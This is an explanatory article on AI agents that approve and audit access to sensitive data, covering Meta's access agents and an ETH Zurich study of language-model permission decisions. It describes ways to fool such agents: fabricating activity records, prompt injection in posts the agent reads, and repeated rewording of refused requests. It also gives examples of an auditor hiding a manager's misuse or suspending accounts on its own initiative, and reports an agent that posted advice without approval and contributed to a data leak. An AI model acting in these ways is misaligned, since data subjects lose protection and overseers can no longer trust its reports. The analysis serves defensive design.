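# AI agents as gatekeepers and auditors of people's access to sensitive data

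## What it means for an AI to guard and audit access to data

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or delete stored information. Hospitals, police forces and banks keep records that some staff need for their work and others should not see. For decades, written rules and human approvers determined who got access, but organisations now give part of this work to AI systems. An AI gatekeeper approves or refuses a person's request for access, or recommends a decision. An AI auditor examines records of past access and flags suspected misuse. Some of these systems are agents built on large language models, while others are much simpler programs that compare a number with a threshold.

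Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the basic model as a wall around each item worth protecting, with a guard at the door who checks each visitor. The guard's job is hard because, as the paper notes, the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. A password that keeps strangers out does not stop a nurse with a valid login from opening a neighbour's file.

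### Requests, owners and logs

The requester is the person who asks for or uses access, and the resource owner is the person or team responsible for the data or system. Many systems require the requester to state a reason, which may be a purpose, a case number or a line of justification. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a requirement a "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access. Such a rule leaves room for human judgement about the need and discourages abuse.

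Once a requester has access, the system logs their activity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its catalogue of security controls that each log entry should establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or files involved. The basic list does not include the person's reason for looking. A log can therefore show that a clerk opened a certain file at ten past two, but not whether the clerk had cause to, so a human or machine auditor has to work out the purpose from the stated reason and the surrounding activity. NIST also tells organisations to review these records for inappropriate or unusual activity, and warns that the log can itself expose personal information.

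### Access decisions before AI

Three methods of access control dominated, and most organisations still use a mix of them. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe them in the order they appeared in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*.

When access is at the owner's discretion, the owner of a file keeps a list of the people who may open it. The owner decides before any particular request arrives, and the decision stands until somebody revisits it. People change jobs and stay on the list, so their privileges accumulate.

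Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. A manager can open one set of files and an analyst another, and new employees get the permissions of their role. The method handles additional conditions poorly. If a hospital wants to limit access to staff who have recently taken privacy training and are on site, it must create a new role for every such combination, a problem known as "role explosion".

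Attribute-based access control evaluates a rule at the moment of the request, using facts about the person, the record and the circumstances. In an example from Hu and colleagues, every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. The same rule covers a new nurse once the staff directory lists the right job title and department. But the rule can use only recorded facts, and it allows a cardiology nurse to view the records of every heart patient, including a former spouse. None of the three methods is good at determining whether this nurse has a reason to read this file today, and organisations hope AI will help with that.

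Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An AI auditor that only needs to read a log should therefore have no power to edit it.

Separation of duties means that no one has enough power to abuse the system alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. A stricter form, the two-person rule, requires a second authorised user to complete what the first one started. For access to data, NIST wants different staff to administer access controls and audits. An organisation that uses the same language model to approve requests and audit the approvals has arguably broken this principle, even if the two run as separate programs. A plausible lie that persuades the model to approve a request is likely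 to persuade it again during the audit.

### Why organisations want AI in the role

Much of the reason to give this work to an AI is its volume. Axelsson estimated in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an installation with a couple of dozen users could produce on the order of a million audit records a day, more than any security officer could read. On the approval side, Meta (2025), which has built agents to handle its employees' data requests, reports that people are spending more and more time managing and obtaining access.

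Human reviewers are also poor at refusing access. Many organisations hold periodic access reviews, in which managers confirm or revoke each of their staff's permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, a 2024 study, reports that the people who decide "only marginally revoke authorizations", although the reviews are slow and costly. Microsoft, which was promoting a product, similarly said that reviewers face long lists with little context and rubber-stamp them. After interviews with ten experts, the 2024 study tested one remedy, changing the default choice, on 102 participants. Their revocations changed significantly, and the reviews took less time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to show reviewers a machine's suggestions, but it also suggests that a bad default could sway them. The general tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is called automation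 bias.

### Four powers: recommend, flag, suspend, decide

How much harm a mistaken AI can do depends on what it may do without a person's approval. The weakest power is to recommend, which is all Microsoft's Access Review Agent could do. As Microsoft described it, the agent looked for open access reviews, gathered evidence on each, and proposed "approve" or "deny" with a written justification, and the human reviewer made the decision. The justification could draw on information that Microsoft did not always make available to reviewers outside the review, such as the history of earlier access requests. Reviewers without that information relied on the justification for some of the facts as well as for the advice. Microsoft no longer includes the agent in its list of available agents. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a third-party log of edits to the company's manuals, records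 the removal of the agent's section on 1 April 2026.

An AI that can flag cases for review chooses which ones a person will look at. This power is easy to underestimate, because usually nobody sees the cases it doesn't flag. If the AI instead made a recommendation on every case, a reviewer could still disagree with any of them.

An AI that can suspend access can impose a lockout, which automatically blocks a person's access until someone reviews the case. Saltzer and Schroeder described the dilemma in 1975. If the data's owner lets a doubtful user continue, sensitive data may leak, but if the owner cuts the user off at once, the work may suffer badly. A lockout puts protecting the data first, so an innocent person can lose access and have their work disrupted before any human has reviewed the case.

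At the highest level of authority, the system grants or refuses access and no person confirms the decision. Some designs mix automatic and human decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that enforces a language model's decision when the model's confidence is high and passes uncertain cases to the user.

An AI system's formal authority can differ from its power in practice. If reviewers accept every recommendation, a system that is only authorized to recommend is in effect making the decisions.

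### Rules, anomaly detectors, classifiers and agents

People use the word "AI" for at least four sorts of machinery in this field, and they fail differently.

A rule is a fixed condition written in advance, such as "raise an alert if one account opens more than fifty files in an hour". Anyone can read it and predict what it will do. It catches only the misconduct its author thought of, and a person who knows the limit can avoid the alert by opening no more than fifty files an hour.

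An anomaly detector learns from past activity what is normal for a person or a group and reports departures from it. Axelsson thought this method might catch abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write down as rules. He also noted that an attacker can teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal, for instance by increasing it slowly. Unusual behaviour is also often innocent, because people cover for colleagues, change projects and work late before deadlines.

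A classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled as proper or improper. Any misuse that nobody noticed at the time is labelled "proper" in this training data. The classifier gives each new case a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

A language-model agent can read free text, look things up with other software, take several steps and write out its reasons. For example, it can compare a requester's explanation with the ticket it cites and with the requester's recent work. This flexibility makes such agents appealing, but the requester writes part of what the model reads and so has a chance to persuade it.

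A system that uses a language model is not necessarily an agent. In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to read a structured request and return "allow" or "deny" with an explanation, in a single step. They tested it on an invented class-management system with rules such as "a reviewer may not be the author of the homework". The model reached 98.5% accuracy, against 58.5% for a baseline based on attributes, 27.5% for one based on the owner's discretion and 14.5% for one based on roles. These margins need careful reading because a program that evaluated the written policies had generated the correct answers, so working rules for every case already existed. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a written policy from examples, but it does not address the harder question of whether a requester's reason is true.

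### How such a system goes wrong

Suppose a city housing office keeps files on its tenants' incomes, debts and addresses. To open one, a caseworker enters a case number and a short reason. An AI gatekeeper checks the request, and an AI auditor goes through the log every night with instructions to flag anything suspicious to the head of data protection.

A false positive is a legitimate request that the gatekeeper refuses, or an innocent person whom the auditor flags. For example, the auditor might report a caseworker who opens forty files from unfamiliar streets while covering a sick colleague's district for a week.

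A false negative is an improper request that gets approved, or misuse that goes unflagged. For example, a clerk with a normal workload also looks up the address of a former girlfriend who has moved to get away from him. The auditor doesn't flag the lookup because it is one of thirty and looks routine.

Gaming happens when requesters learn how the system judges them and word their requests to pass. Staff in the office discover that the system always approves requests containing the words "arrears review" and any open case number, so they begin to enter both for everything. Some do it to hide misuse and others to save typing, which makes the stated reasons less useful as evidence against anyone.

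Overreach occurs when the gatekeeper or auditor, or the people who run it, go beyond the task and powers it was given. For example, an auditor that is only supposed to flag problems might search a caseworker's email for a motive and then suspend her account on its own initiative. Overreach can also occur when the software stays within its limits, as when a manager starts using its nightly reports to see who comes back late from lunch.

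Collusion means that the AI favours or shields a person or another AI that it should check. For example, the auditor records in its working notes that the office manager has been reading a local journalist's file, but omits this from its report to the head of data protection. From outside, this looks the same as a false negative, because in both cases a bad access goes unflagged. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the auditor produced its report, such as those working notes, or a pattern of misses that all benefit the same party.

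Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access by default, partly because a mistaken refusal is detected quickly while a mistaken grant may go unnoticed in normal use. A caseworker who cannot open a file will complain that morning, but a tenant whose address leaked may never find out. An organisation that counts complaints will therefore see many of its mistaken refusals and very few of its mistaken grants.

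### Precision, recall and the base rate

Two fractions describe how well an auditor does:

precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

recall = true flags ÷ (true flags + missed cases)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, and recall is the share of misuse that gets flagged. Axelsson calls them the "Bayesian detection rate" and the "detection rate". Both depend on counts that an organisation seldom has in full. Recall is especially hard to measure because it depends on the number of cases nobody has found.

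Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all people or requests that actually involve misuse. If 10 of an organisation's 10,000 staff misuse data, the base rate is 0.1%. An auditor that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 9 of the 10 misusers and about 200 of the 9,990 innocent staff. Its precision would be 9 ÷ 209, or roughly 4%.

The result surprises most people because an auditor that correctly clears 98% of innocent staff sounds reliable. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, since this auditor classifies about 98% of the workforce correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would score 99.9%.

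Only the false-positive rate changes from row to row here:

| Innocent staff wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | about 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Raising recall does far less. If the auditor caught all 10 misusers and still flagged 2% of the innocent, precision would rise only to just under 5%. The general formula explains why. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

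precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. More than half the flags are correct only if f is below r·b ÷ (1 − b), which is about 0.09% in this example. The same arithmetic applies to a gatekeeper, with requests in place of people and refusals in place of flags.

Axelsson considered a harsher case, counting log records instead of staff. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten of a million records. Even with perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, only about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only around 2% would be. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to such odds, so he relied on studies of power station and factory operators, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings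 are false. By that standard, even the 0.1% row in the table is not good enough.

A list of 209 names on which only 4% are guilty may still be useful to an auditor that only flags people. Misuse is about 43 times as common on that list as in the whole workforce, and discreetly checking 209 people is feasible, while checking 10,000 is not. The same list would be a terrible basis for lockouts, because about 200 innocent people would lose access to their work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a problem of how to respond. Acting on every signal wastes effort when so few users are offenders, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" to govern the response.

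Wrongful flags add up over repeated audits. An auditor that wrongly flags 2% of innocent staff each month would flag more than a fifth of them at least once in a year if its errors were random. Real errors are seldom random, and are more likely to fall repeatedly on people whose legitimate work looks unusual, such as the caseworker who fills in for everyone else.

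## Meta's agents for employees' data requests

Meta's data warehouse holds the tables that its staff query for analysis, reports and training AI models. In August 2025, Meta described two language-model agents that handle employees' requests for access to restricted data in the warehouse. A data-user agent helps the employee seeking access, and a data-owner agent helps the team responsible for the data.

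Before AI projects spread through the company, most access decisions were local. Engineers found data by asking teammates or reading other people's code, and data owners gave access to closely related teams, often knowing what the requester was working on. AI work draws on data from all over the warehouse, so owners now get requests from people they know nothing about. The agents are meant to supply the missing knowledge.

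### One request, step by step

Suppose an analyst investigating a sudden fall in video uploads tries to query a restricted table, and the warehouse blocks the query. The system already has a record of who tried to open what, so the analyst doesn't have to describe the request from scratch. A triage agent coordinates three sub-agents. One looks for an alternative to the restricted data, such as a less sensitive table, an existing analysis, or a version of the query that leaves out the restricted columns. Another arranges a limited look at the data, which Meta calls a partial data preview. The third drafts a formal permission request and negotiates with the data-owner agent.

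Meta described the preview in the most detail. The data-user agent first works out why the analyst wants the data. Employees can declare a purpose by taking on a role that matches their current task, but roles don't cover every purpose, so the agent also infers one from recent activity. It uses the analyst's code changes, tasks, posts, incident reports, dashboards and documents, along with their profile and the form of the query. In Meta's example, an engineer is woken at midnight because a data pipeline failed, so whatever they query next probably concerns the failure.

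The data-owner agent then identifies the tables the query would touch. It fetches their summaries and column descriptions, along with the owner's standard operating procedure, which is drawn from rules, wiki pages and past interactions. Such a procedure might let analysts see upload times, but not account names, during an outage. A language model uses this information to produce a decision with reasons. Finally, a rule-based program calculates the risk, and the decision must be consistent with that calculation. Meta has not published the program's rules or explained whether they can reverse a mistaken refusal as well as stop a risky approval.

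The data-owner agent also configures access rules for the team in advance. A wrong decision on the analyst's request exposes the results of one query, but a mistake in a rule could do more damage because it exposes the data to everyone the rule covers.

### What each safeguard catches

The data-access budget limits how much data an employee can access each day. Meta bases it on how much the person typically accesses and calls it the first line of defence. If someone fools the agents, or the agents malfunction and approve everything, the budget limits how much data is exposed that day. It protects much less against an employee who steals data slowly. With a budget of 100 records a day (an invented figure, since Meta gives none), that employee could copy 30,000 records in 300 days without exceeding it.

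Basing the budget on past use also gives the largest allowances to the heaviest users of data, who could do the most harm. Someone who has just joined, changed teams or taken over a sick colleague's work may run out partway through the day, because their past use is a poor guide to what they need now. If the budget follows recent use, an employee can raise it by running large, harmless queries for a few weeks, a weakness it shares with anomaly detectors.

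Two queries on the same table can reveal very different things. One might return average uploads by country and the other every upload by a named person, and ordinary permission to read the table allows both. Meta's query-level control can treat them differently because it examines the form of each query, including whether it aggregates the data or takes a random sample. Totals can still reveal information about one person. An employee who asks for the combined spending of ten people, and then of nine of them, can subtract to find what the tenth spent. A check that considers each query alone could approve both, and Meta does not say whether its system compares a query with earlier ones.

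Partial previews help avoid giving people more access than they need. People exploring a dataset usually need only a small fraction of it, and a preview lets them find out whether a table is useful before anyone considers granting full access.

Meta says the rule-based risk check defends against attacks on the AI agent and malfunctions of it. Someone who sways the language model with a clever explanation still can't change the result of a fixed calculation, as long as that calculation uses only facts such as the sensitivity of the columns. If it also uses the purpose the model inferred, anyone who fools the model also influences the check.

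Meta keeps audit records of the queries, the context, the final outputs and the steps the agents took in each case. Unlike an ordinary access log, these records show an investigator what purpose the agent inferred and from what evidence. The model's written reasons are weaker evidence of why it made a decision, because a language model can produce a plausible justification that doesn't reflect what drove its choice.

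Such records are sensitive. In June 2026 Meta paused a separate programme that tracked employees' keystrokes and screens, after records from it became accessible to other staff. According to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, the records included private conversations and performance data, though Meta had no indication at the time that employees had improperly accessed them. The access agents collect less intrusive material, but they too have to assemble a detailed record of each employee's activity.

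Owners can review the agents' decisions in a dedicated tool and send feedback, which Meta uses to update its tests. Their reviews could expose a procedure that the model keeps misreading, but only if owners find the time to do them.

### Testing against past decisions

Every day, Meta runs the preview system on a set of real past requests to catch changes that make it worse. Each request is linked to the requester's activity and profile and to the queries they ran. A daily test is sensible because a new version of the model or a small edit to its instructions can unintentionally shift many decisions at once.

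Meta also does not explain where the test's correct answer for each past request came from. The most likely source is the human owners' decisions at the time, in which case the test counts their mistakes as correct answers. For example, if 20 of 1,000 past requests were improper, and the owners refused 5 of those and approved everything else, a model that copied the owners would score 100% while approving the same 15 improper requests. A model that decided every case correctly would score 98.5%, because the test would count its 15 extra refusals as errors. Engineers who tuned the system to raise its score would be training it to repeat the owners' errors.

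Human approvers probably do grant access too readily, since reviewers rarely revoke it. Testers could avoid the problem by adding their own requests that they know should be denied.

Meta lists accuracy and recall among the measures it tracks but has published no value for either. It has also not published the system's precision, its rates of wrongful refusals and approvals, or the number of requests it handles. Nor has it reported how often a person overruled the agents or how often the risk check overrode the language model. Without these last two figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the agents decide better than the owners they assist, or how much of the safety comes from the model rather than the fixed rules around it.

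### Where a dishonest employee could push

The employee produces most of the evidence from which the agent infers a purpose. Someone who wants to look up a former partner could create a task about login failures, open the relevant dashboard, post a question about it, and then run the query. This takes more effort than typing a false reason into a form, and it leaves a trail that an investigator might later find suspicious, but it is not very hard for a person who knows what the system reads. In the case of the midnight engineer, a real pipeline failure would make any query in the next hour look innocent, even one unrelated to the repair.

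Honest employees can lose out if they leave too little for the agent to read. A lawyer or manager who works mostly in meetings and phone calls may appear to have no reason to request the data.

A requester could also plant instructions in a document or post that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for agent developers, treats this as an unsolved weakness of all language models. It says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously and requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

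The access agents arguably have all three. They read text that employees wrote, they work with sensitive data, and their decisions grant access to some of it. A colleague's post may be more trustworthy than a stranger's email, and the guideline's example of an internal coding agent relies on a similar distinction by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. That works less well for a gatekeeper, because the author of the text may be the person whose request it is judging. On this reading, the design meets Meta's standard only while a human approves the result or the risk check is good enough to replace one. The guideline also notes that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

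Policy Zones, another of Meta's systems for the same warehouse, enforces purposes differently. According to Meta, staff attach a label such as "messaging data" to a dataset, and a central configuration lists the purposes for which jobs may use it. Software checks each job's purpose against the list and normally lets the results flow only into datasets with the same label. The system doesn't rely on a model to guess anyone's motives. But somebody has to define the permitted purposes in advance, and the labels can't be used to decide whether an analyst has a good reason to look at a particular table at a particular time. The agents can try to judge that, but doing so makes them open to persuasion.

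Meta separated the two agents so that each could concentrate on its own part of the problem, and this gives the data owner an agent to represent its interests. But the negotiation between the agents adds another weakness, because the data-owner agent learns the purpose of a request from the data-user agent, whose task is to help the employee get access. If the data-user agent summarizes the purpose as "investigating a fall in uploads" and omits that the analyst created the task ten minutes before the query, the data-owner agent lacks the most important fact in the case.

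Software can also keep resubmitting a request when a person might give up from fatigue or embarrassment. If an improper request had a 2% chance of approval each time, and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. Reworded versions of one request are not independent, but a data-user agent that adjusts its wording after each refusal might succeed more often than that. Meta does not mention a limit on attempts or say whether both agents run on the same underlying model. If they do, they are likely to make the same mistakes, even without any tendency of models to favour other AIs.

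### From human approval to automatic approval

In August 2025 Meta kept a human in the loop for permission requests but expected the agents to become more autonomous over time, and ten months later they had. *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's access-management tool now handles triage and automatic approval "where policy permits". When a request is too broad, the tool can fall back on narrower access. Mangtani's abstract for the accompanying talk (2026) calls the tool AccessMate and associates it with "zero standing permissions", the principle that people have no permanent access and get it only when they need it. Temporary access limits the harm from a mistaken approval but creates more requests to judge.

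Meta aimed to cut interruptions from hours or days to seconds or minutes, but Mangtani and colleagues give no measurements. They argue for speed partly on security grounds, since people avoid the approved route when a workaround is faster. An analyst who waits two days for permission may ask a colleague to export the table instead, and then no gatekeeper examines the transfer. The argument has some force, but a fast approval also removes the owner's chance to notice something odd, so its value depends on how often the automatic decisions are right. Mangtani and colleagues don't report error rates, which policies permit automatic approval, or what share of requests still reaches a person.

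Many of the requests now come from AI agents that work on an employee's behalf. By default, such an agent can see everything the employee can, so a senior engineer's assistant could read a great deal of data to answer a trivial question. Meta has begun to add an identifier for the agent to the employee's credentials so that other systems can distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. A separate layer of access control uses that identifier, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's environment to decide whether to allow the request, deny it, or return aggregated or redacted data. Aggregation and redaction reduce the harm when an agent is wrongly suspected, because it might still get totals or a table with the names removed.

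Meta has also built a closed environment, DataVM, that relies less on judging the purpose of a request at the start. The agent submits a question and receives a controlled reference to the result, without seeing the raw data. Software inside DataVM can search widely, but before an answer leaves, the system checks which data produced it, how sensitive those data are, and whether the person asking may see them. This seems better suited to exploratory work, where even an honest analyst may not know in advance which table they need.

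Some difficulties in the original design remain. Mangtani and colleagues say they have not solved how to combine policies when agents delegate to one another or collaborate, and Meta has not finished making actions traceable to the responsible agent across all its systems.

### Agents that investigate suspected misuse

Meta also uses AI to audit access to data. In *Autonomous Policy Validation*, a talk at the SREcon conference in Seattle on 24 March 2026, Huang (2026) presented agents that check suspected violations of the company's User Data Access Policy. Huang leads AI work in the part of Meta that detects and responds to security threats. To "automate and augment" investigations, the agents analyse logs and reason about "artifacts", presumably items such as tasks and documents that might explain why someone accessed data. USENIX, which runs the conference, has an abstract on its page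 for the talk but no slides or recording.

The word "validation" suggests that the agents work at a second stage, after something else has raised a suspicion. A second stage can help a great deal when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, an auditor flags 209 employees, of whom 9 are guilty. If a second check cleared 95% of the 200 innocent people and confirmed 8 of the 9 guilty ones, 18 names would remain and precision would rise from 4% to 44%. However, one guilty person would be cleared, probably for good, and ten innocent people would still be on the list. The gain also depends on the second check having some independent evidence. If an innocent access looked suspicious because the employee left no record of the reason, an agent that searches the same records will not find one either.

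If those ten people are found to have violated Meta's published code of conduct, they could face dismissal and "financial consequences" (Meta, 2026). The equivalent passage in an older version, Meta's *Keep Building Better*, mentioned dismissal but not financial consequences. In that version, Meta promised fair and thorough investigations in which it would try to hear all sides, required employees to cooperate and answer truthfully, and allowed for referral to the police. Huang describes the setting as having a low tolerance for risk. The abstract gives no error rates, and leaves open whether an investigator must confirm an agent's finding before Meta acts on it, or whether anyone re-examines the cases that the agents dismiss.

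An auditing agent would need to catch cases like one under criminal investigation in London. According to The Next Web's *Former Meta engineer probed over 30,000 private Facebook photos* (2026), police suspect that an engineer wrote a program to extract about 30,000 private photographs while evading Meta's checks for suspicious internal access. Meta discovered the breach before April 2025, dismissed him, notified the affected users and upgraded its systems. Police arrested him in November 2025 and released him on bail. Neither Meta nor the police have disclosed how the program avoided detection, so the case doesn't show whether the newer agents would have missed it. It suggests that the most damaging insiders may be people who understand the monitoring well enough to design around it. An agent that only examines suspicions raised by other software would never receive their cases.

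### The exposure of March 2026

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta contributed to a leak of sensitive data inside the company. The agent was a general assistant for engineers, not the system that approves access. The Information, which broke the story, described the agent as an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks for a user.

An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used the agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this made large amounts of company and user data available for about two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level, as NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports.

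Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled", that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. This is a fair account of who changed the settings, but it omits that the agent posted its answer without approval. That post was a small case of overreach, and it put the bad advice in front of the engineer who used it. The agent was not the only cause. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report cited additional problems without specifying them, and that a source saw no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

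In this episode, a system change exposed the data to people who had not requested it, so even an accurate access-approval agent would have had no request to refuse. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, observed in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent giving the advice needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access, to cause a breach. The agent's post carried a disclaimer, and according to Clayton, the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew the advice came from an AI. A data owner who reads an agent's recommendation to approve a request is in much the same position, so labeling the recommendation as AI-written may do little to make the owner check it.

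## How well language models decide permission requests: the ETH Zurich study

Meta has published no error rates for its access agents, so the best public evidence on how well language models judge requests comes from experiments. Groschupp and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, had 307 smartphone users and several models decide on the same requests from phone apps for data such as location or photos. The models acted as gatekeepers on a person's behalf.

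### The experiment

Participants in the UK and the US first wrote a privacy statement, a short account of how they felt about sharing data. They followed four guiding questions about how comfortable they were with sharing, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which information they considered sensitive, and what made them trust someone. The median participant spent about eight minutes on this. Some wrote sweeping rules, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", while others described a balance.

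They then decided on requests from 14 popular Android apps for access to the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Of the 111 different requests, 84 named only the app and the permission, and the other 27 also described what the user was doing at the time. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions and sorted the 27 described requests into three classes:

- Six were essential, meaning that the user had started something the app could not do without the permission. For example, WhatsApp asks for the camera when the user starts a video call. The expected answer is to approve.
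- Six were sensitive, meaning that the permission brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app or the moment. For example, Instagram asks for the camera after the user likes a post. The expected answer is to refuse.
- Fifteen were discretionary, such as Uber asking for the calendar so that it can suggest rides. These have no expected answer.

The researchers gave six general models each request, its context, and instructions to weigh the risks against the benefits. For two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, they also ran a personalised version that read the participant's privacy statement before deciding.

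### Four ways to score one decision

Most of these requests have no agreed right answer, so Groschupp and colleagues scored the models against four substitutes: the participants' majority decision, each participant's own decision, the participant's reconsidered decision after reading the model's reasons, and a fixed baseline of expected answers for essential and sensitive requests.

The four ways of judging a decision can give different results for the same request. In one request, Airbnb asks for the current location of a user who is searching for a place to stay in three months' time. Of the 147 participants who decided on this request, 71% approved it. The researchers had classed it as sensitive, so the baseline answer is to refuse. The general GPT-4o refused, which was wrong according to the majority but right according to the baseline and for the 29% of participants who had also refused.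 If a participant who had approved the request changed their mind after reading the model's explanation, the refusal would then count as correct for that participant too.

People's own decisions are also an unreliable guide. Participants who reported which permissions they had granted on their real phones approved only 77% of those permissions in the study. Participants also often disagreed with each other, and only four of the 15 discretionary requests got the same answer from more than three-quarters of them.

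Organisations that test a gatekeeper against past human decisions, as Meta probably does, face the same difficulty.

### False approvals and false refusals

The general models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% (DeepSeek-V3) to 86% (GPT-4.1) of requests. All six models approved every essential request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six sensitive requests, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. The majority of participants refused four. GPT-4o's one mistake on sensitive requests was letting WhatsApp see the user's photos so that it could delete blurry ones and free up storage. The researchers suggest that some models approve sensitive requests when the app's offer sounds plausible enough.

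Agreement with individuals was lower, at about 67% for both GPT-4o and Mistral, because a model that gives everyone the same answer will be wrong for the minority. The general Mistral model agreed with only 27% of one participant's decisions. Giving the models the privacy statements raised average agreement to about 70% for both.

The table below breaks down GPT-4o's errors, treating each participant's own decision as correct. Each figure is a share of all decisions in the class. The false refusals were calculated by subtraction from the published agreement rates.

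| Type of request | False approvals, general | False approvals, personalised | False refusals, general | False refusals, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No situation described | 13% | 9% | 19% | 20% |
| Discretionary | 37% | 18% | 6% | 16% |
| Essential | 8% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Sensitive | 10% | 7% | 39% | 38% |
| All | 16% | 10% | 17% | 19% |

Personalisation helped most with discretionary requests, where it halved false approvals but more than doubled false refusals. The 38% of false refusals on sensitive requests is less alarming than it looks, because participants had approved 45% of these requests and the baseline was to refuse them. The personalised GPT-4o and the participant disagreed about a sensitive request in 439 cases, and the model's decision matched the baseline in 85% of them. The other 64 cases are more worrying, because the model approved a request against both the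 participant's decision and the baseline.

### How the estimate of 79% to 99% arises

Participants also reviewed up to eight of the personalised GPT-4o's decisions, along with its reasons. Where they had disagreed with the model, they preferred its decision 49% of the time, and about 60% of the time when its decision was the stricter one. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's reasons pointed to something participants had missed or were only persuasive.

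These second thoughts feed into the study's estimate that the model decided correctly between 79% and 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. If a is the rate of agreement with the participant's first decision, and c is the share of disagreements in which the model turned out to be right, then

adjusted success = a + (1 − a)·c.

For requests with no situation described, the model's decisions matched participants' 71% of the time, and participants preferred its choice in 55% of the disagreements they reviewed. Applying that 55% to all disagreements and counting those cases as matches gives 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.55, or about 87%. Estimates range from 79% for sensitive requests judged by second thoughts to 99% for essential requests judged by the baseline.

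The method favors the model. It re-examines only the cases where the model and the participant disagreed, so the score can rise above the original agreement rate but never fall below it. Any decision they agreed on counts as correct, even if both approved something the baseline would refuse. For sensitive requests, the adjusted success rate against the baseline is 93%, but the model refused only 87% of them. The difference consists of requests that the model and the participant both wrongly approved.

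### Why following people's preferences can be less safe

People tend to grant more access than an app needs, and a model that follows their stated preferences can do the same. When Mistral was given users' privacy statements, its rate of false approvals for sensitive requests, measured against the baseline, rose from 15% to 24%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 17% to 13%, so the effect depends on the model as well as the user.

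A phone user who sets lax preferences is mostly risking their own data, but in an organisation the resource owner sets the preferences and the data are usually about someone else. A manager who tells a gatekeeper to "trust my team and avoid delays" might be happy with its decisions while customers or patients bear the risk.

The benefits of personalisation were also uneven. Agreement with the personalised models rose by more than 50 percentage points for some participants but fell for others, and the lowest agreement rates were only 17% to 22%. The researchers read the statements of the ten participants who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had usually stated a strong view and acted on it. Several of those who lost had written a permissive statement and then refused most requests, or the reverse.

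Showing the model eight examples of a participant's decisions made it more cautious but not more accurate. False approvals fell by 5 to 7 points, but false refusals rose by 7 to 8, and agreement fell by about one point.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Groschupp and colleagues used the model's confidence to determine which cases to pass to a person. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the word it chose, such as "allow" or "deny". An organisation can set separate confidence thresholds for approvals and refusals, because wrongly approving a request has different consequences from wrongly refusing one.

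In the study's highlighted example, the personalised GPT-4o could approve a request only at 100% confidence but could refuse one at 50%. It decided 64% of cases by itself and never approved anything that the participant had refused. However, the study's other figures imply that the model's answer was a refusal for about 64% of all requests even without the thresholds. The thresholds therefore let it carry out its refusals and sent practically all of its approvals to the user, which left almost no opportunity for false approvals. Participants would have approved 30% of the requests that the model decided.

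Such a setting might still suit an organisation with very sensitive data and a quick way to appeal. If many refused employees appealed, though, it would save human approvers less effort than the 64% suggests. For a gatekeeper meant to speed up legitimate work, the more useful figure is how many requests it can approve automatically before false approvals become too common.

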